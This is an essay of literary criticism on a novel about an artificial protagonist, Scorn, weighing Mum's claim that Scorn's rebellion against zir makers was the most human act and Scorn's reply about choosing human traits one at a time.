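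That phrase gives the book its title. An emergent property is one that a system has but none of its parts do. Water is wet, for example, but a single water molecule isn't. People also use the term for behaviour that a system's designers didn't foresee, and the speaker seems to mean both. If so, Tzer Island's guess about the feelings has some support from one of their designers.

The speaker is almost certainly Mum. The quotation doesn't name her, but she says "we" built Scorn, so she must be one of the two mothers, and cycads and ferns introduces the speech with Scorn's discovery of Mum's corporate dealings. She adds that she doesn't regret her choices, though she is "a little sentimental over the collateral". Whether or not she ordered the attack on Scorn, she evidently considers the harm to zem acceptable.

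Her main point is that all Scorn had wanted from the beginning was to rebel against zir parents, which she calls "the most human thing you could possibly have tried to do". She therefore finds it funny that ze fought the humanity zir makers gave zem.

Mum's argument is a clever thing to say to a rebellious child, but it's unfair because nothing Scorn did could have counted against her. She takes credit for making zem human because ze disobeyed, but if ze had obeyed, she could have taken credit for bringing zem up well. She is probably also wrong about zir motive. Scorn left space exploration for something ze found more interesting, and annoying zir mothers was a side effect.

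Two reviews each quote part of Scorn's position. In Skelton's, Scorn calls it "a mistake to try to be more human" as an end in itself. In the review from cycads and ferns, Scorn insists that ze hasn't finished, then says it is "also maladaptive to reject human things only because they're human", or because they are artificially constructed, and touches zir chassis. The "also" suggests that the two remarks belong together. It is less certain that Scorn is speaking to Mum. Ze goes on to tease zir listener about human "greasiness", which sounds more like a talk with Maman once the danger has passed than a reply to someone who is about to get rid of zem.

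Scorn's remarks are a good answer to Mum, whoever is listening. Ze can accept that rebellion is human, and that some of zir feelings began as a human design, while denying that this settles what ze should do. The fact that humans have a trait isn't enough reason to want it or to throw it away. The gesture toward the chassis illustrates why ze shouldn't throw a trait away for being human, since humans made the chassis too and ze would be foolish to give it up for that reason.

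Ze also says ze doesn't want humans' "misaligned relationship with reality", cognitive biases or greasiness. Skelton takes the ending to mean that Scorn never feared becoming human, only becoming the craven and destructive sort of human who has ruined zir world. Mum would be the obvious example. But the faults Scorn names are mostly errors of judgment, and one is a joke about skin. Ze seems to choose human traits one at a time, by whether each would do zem any good.

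Ze was already doing this during the investigation. A NetGalley reviewer opens by quoting Scorn during the case: "Okay, Scorn. Think like a human. Gross. But useful." If Mum is right that Scorn needed those built-in emotions to solve it, the critic who missed the data mining may have been looking for the wrong skill. Scorn had to work out what a member of zir own family had done, and zir feelings about that family probably helped more than data mining would have.
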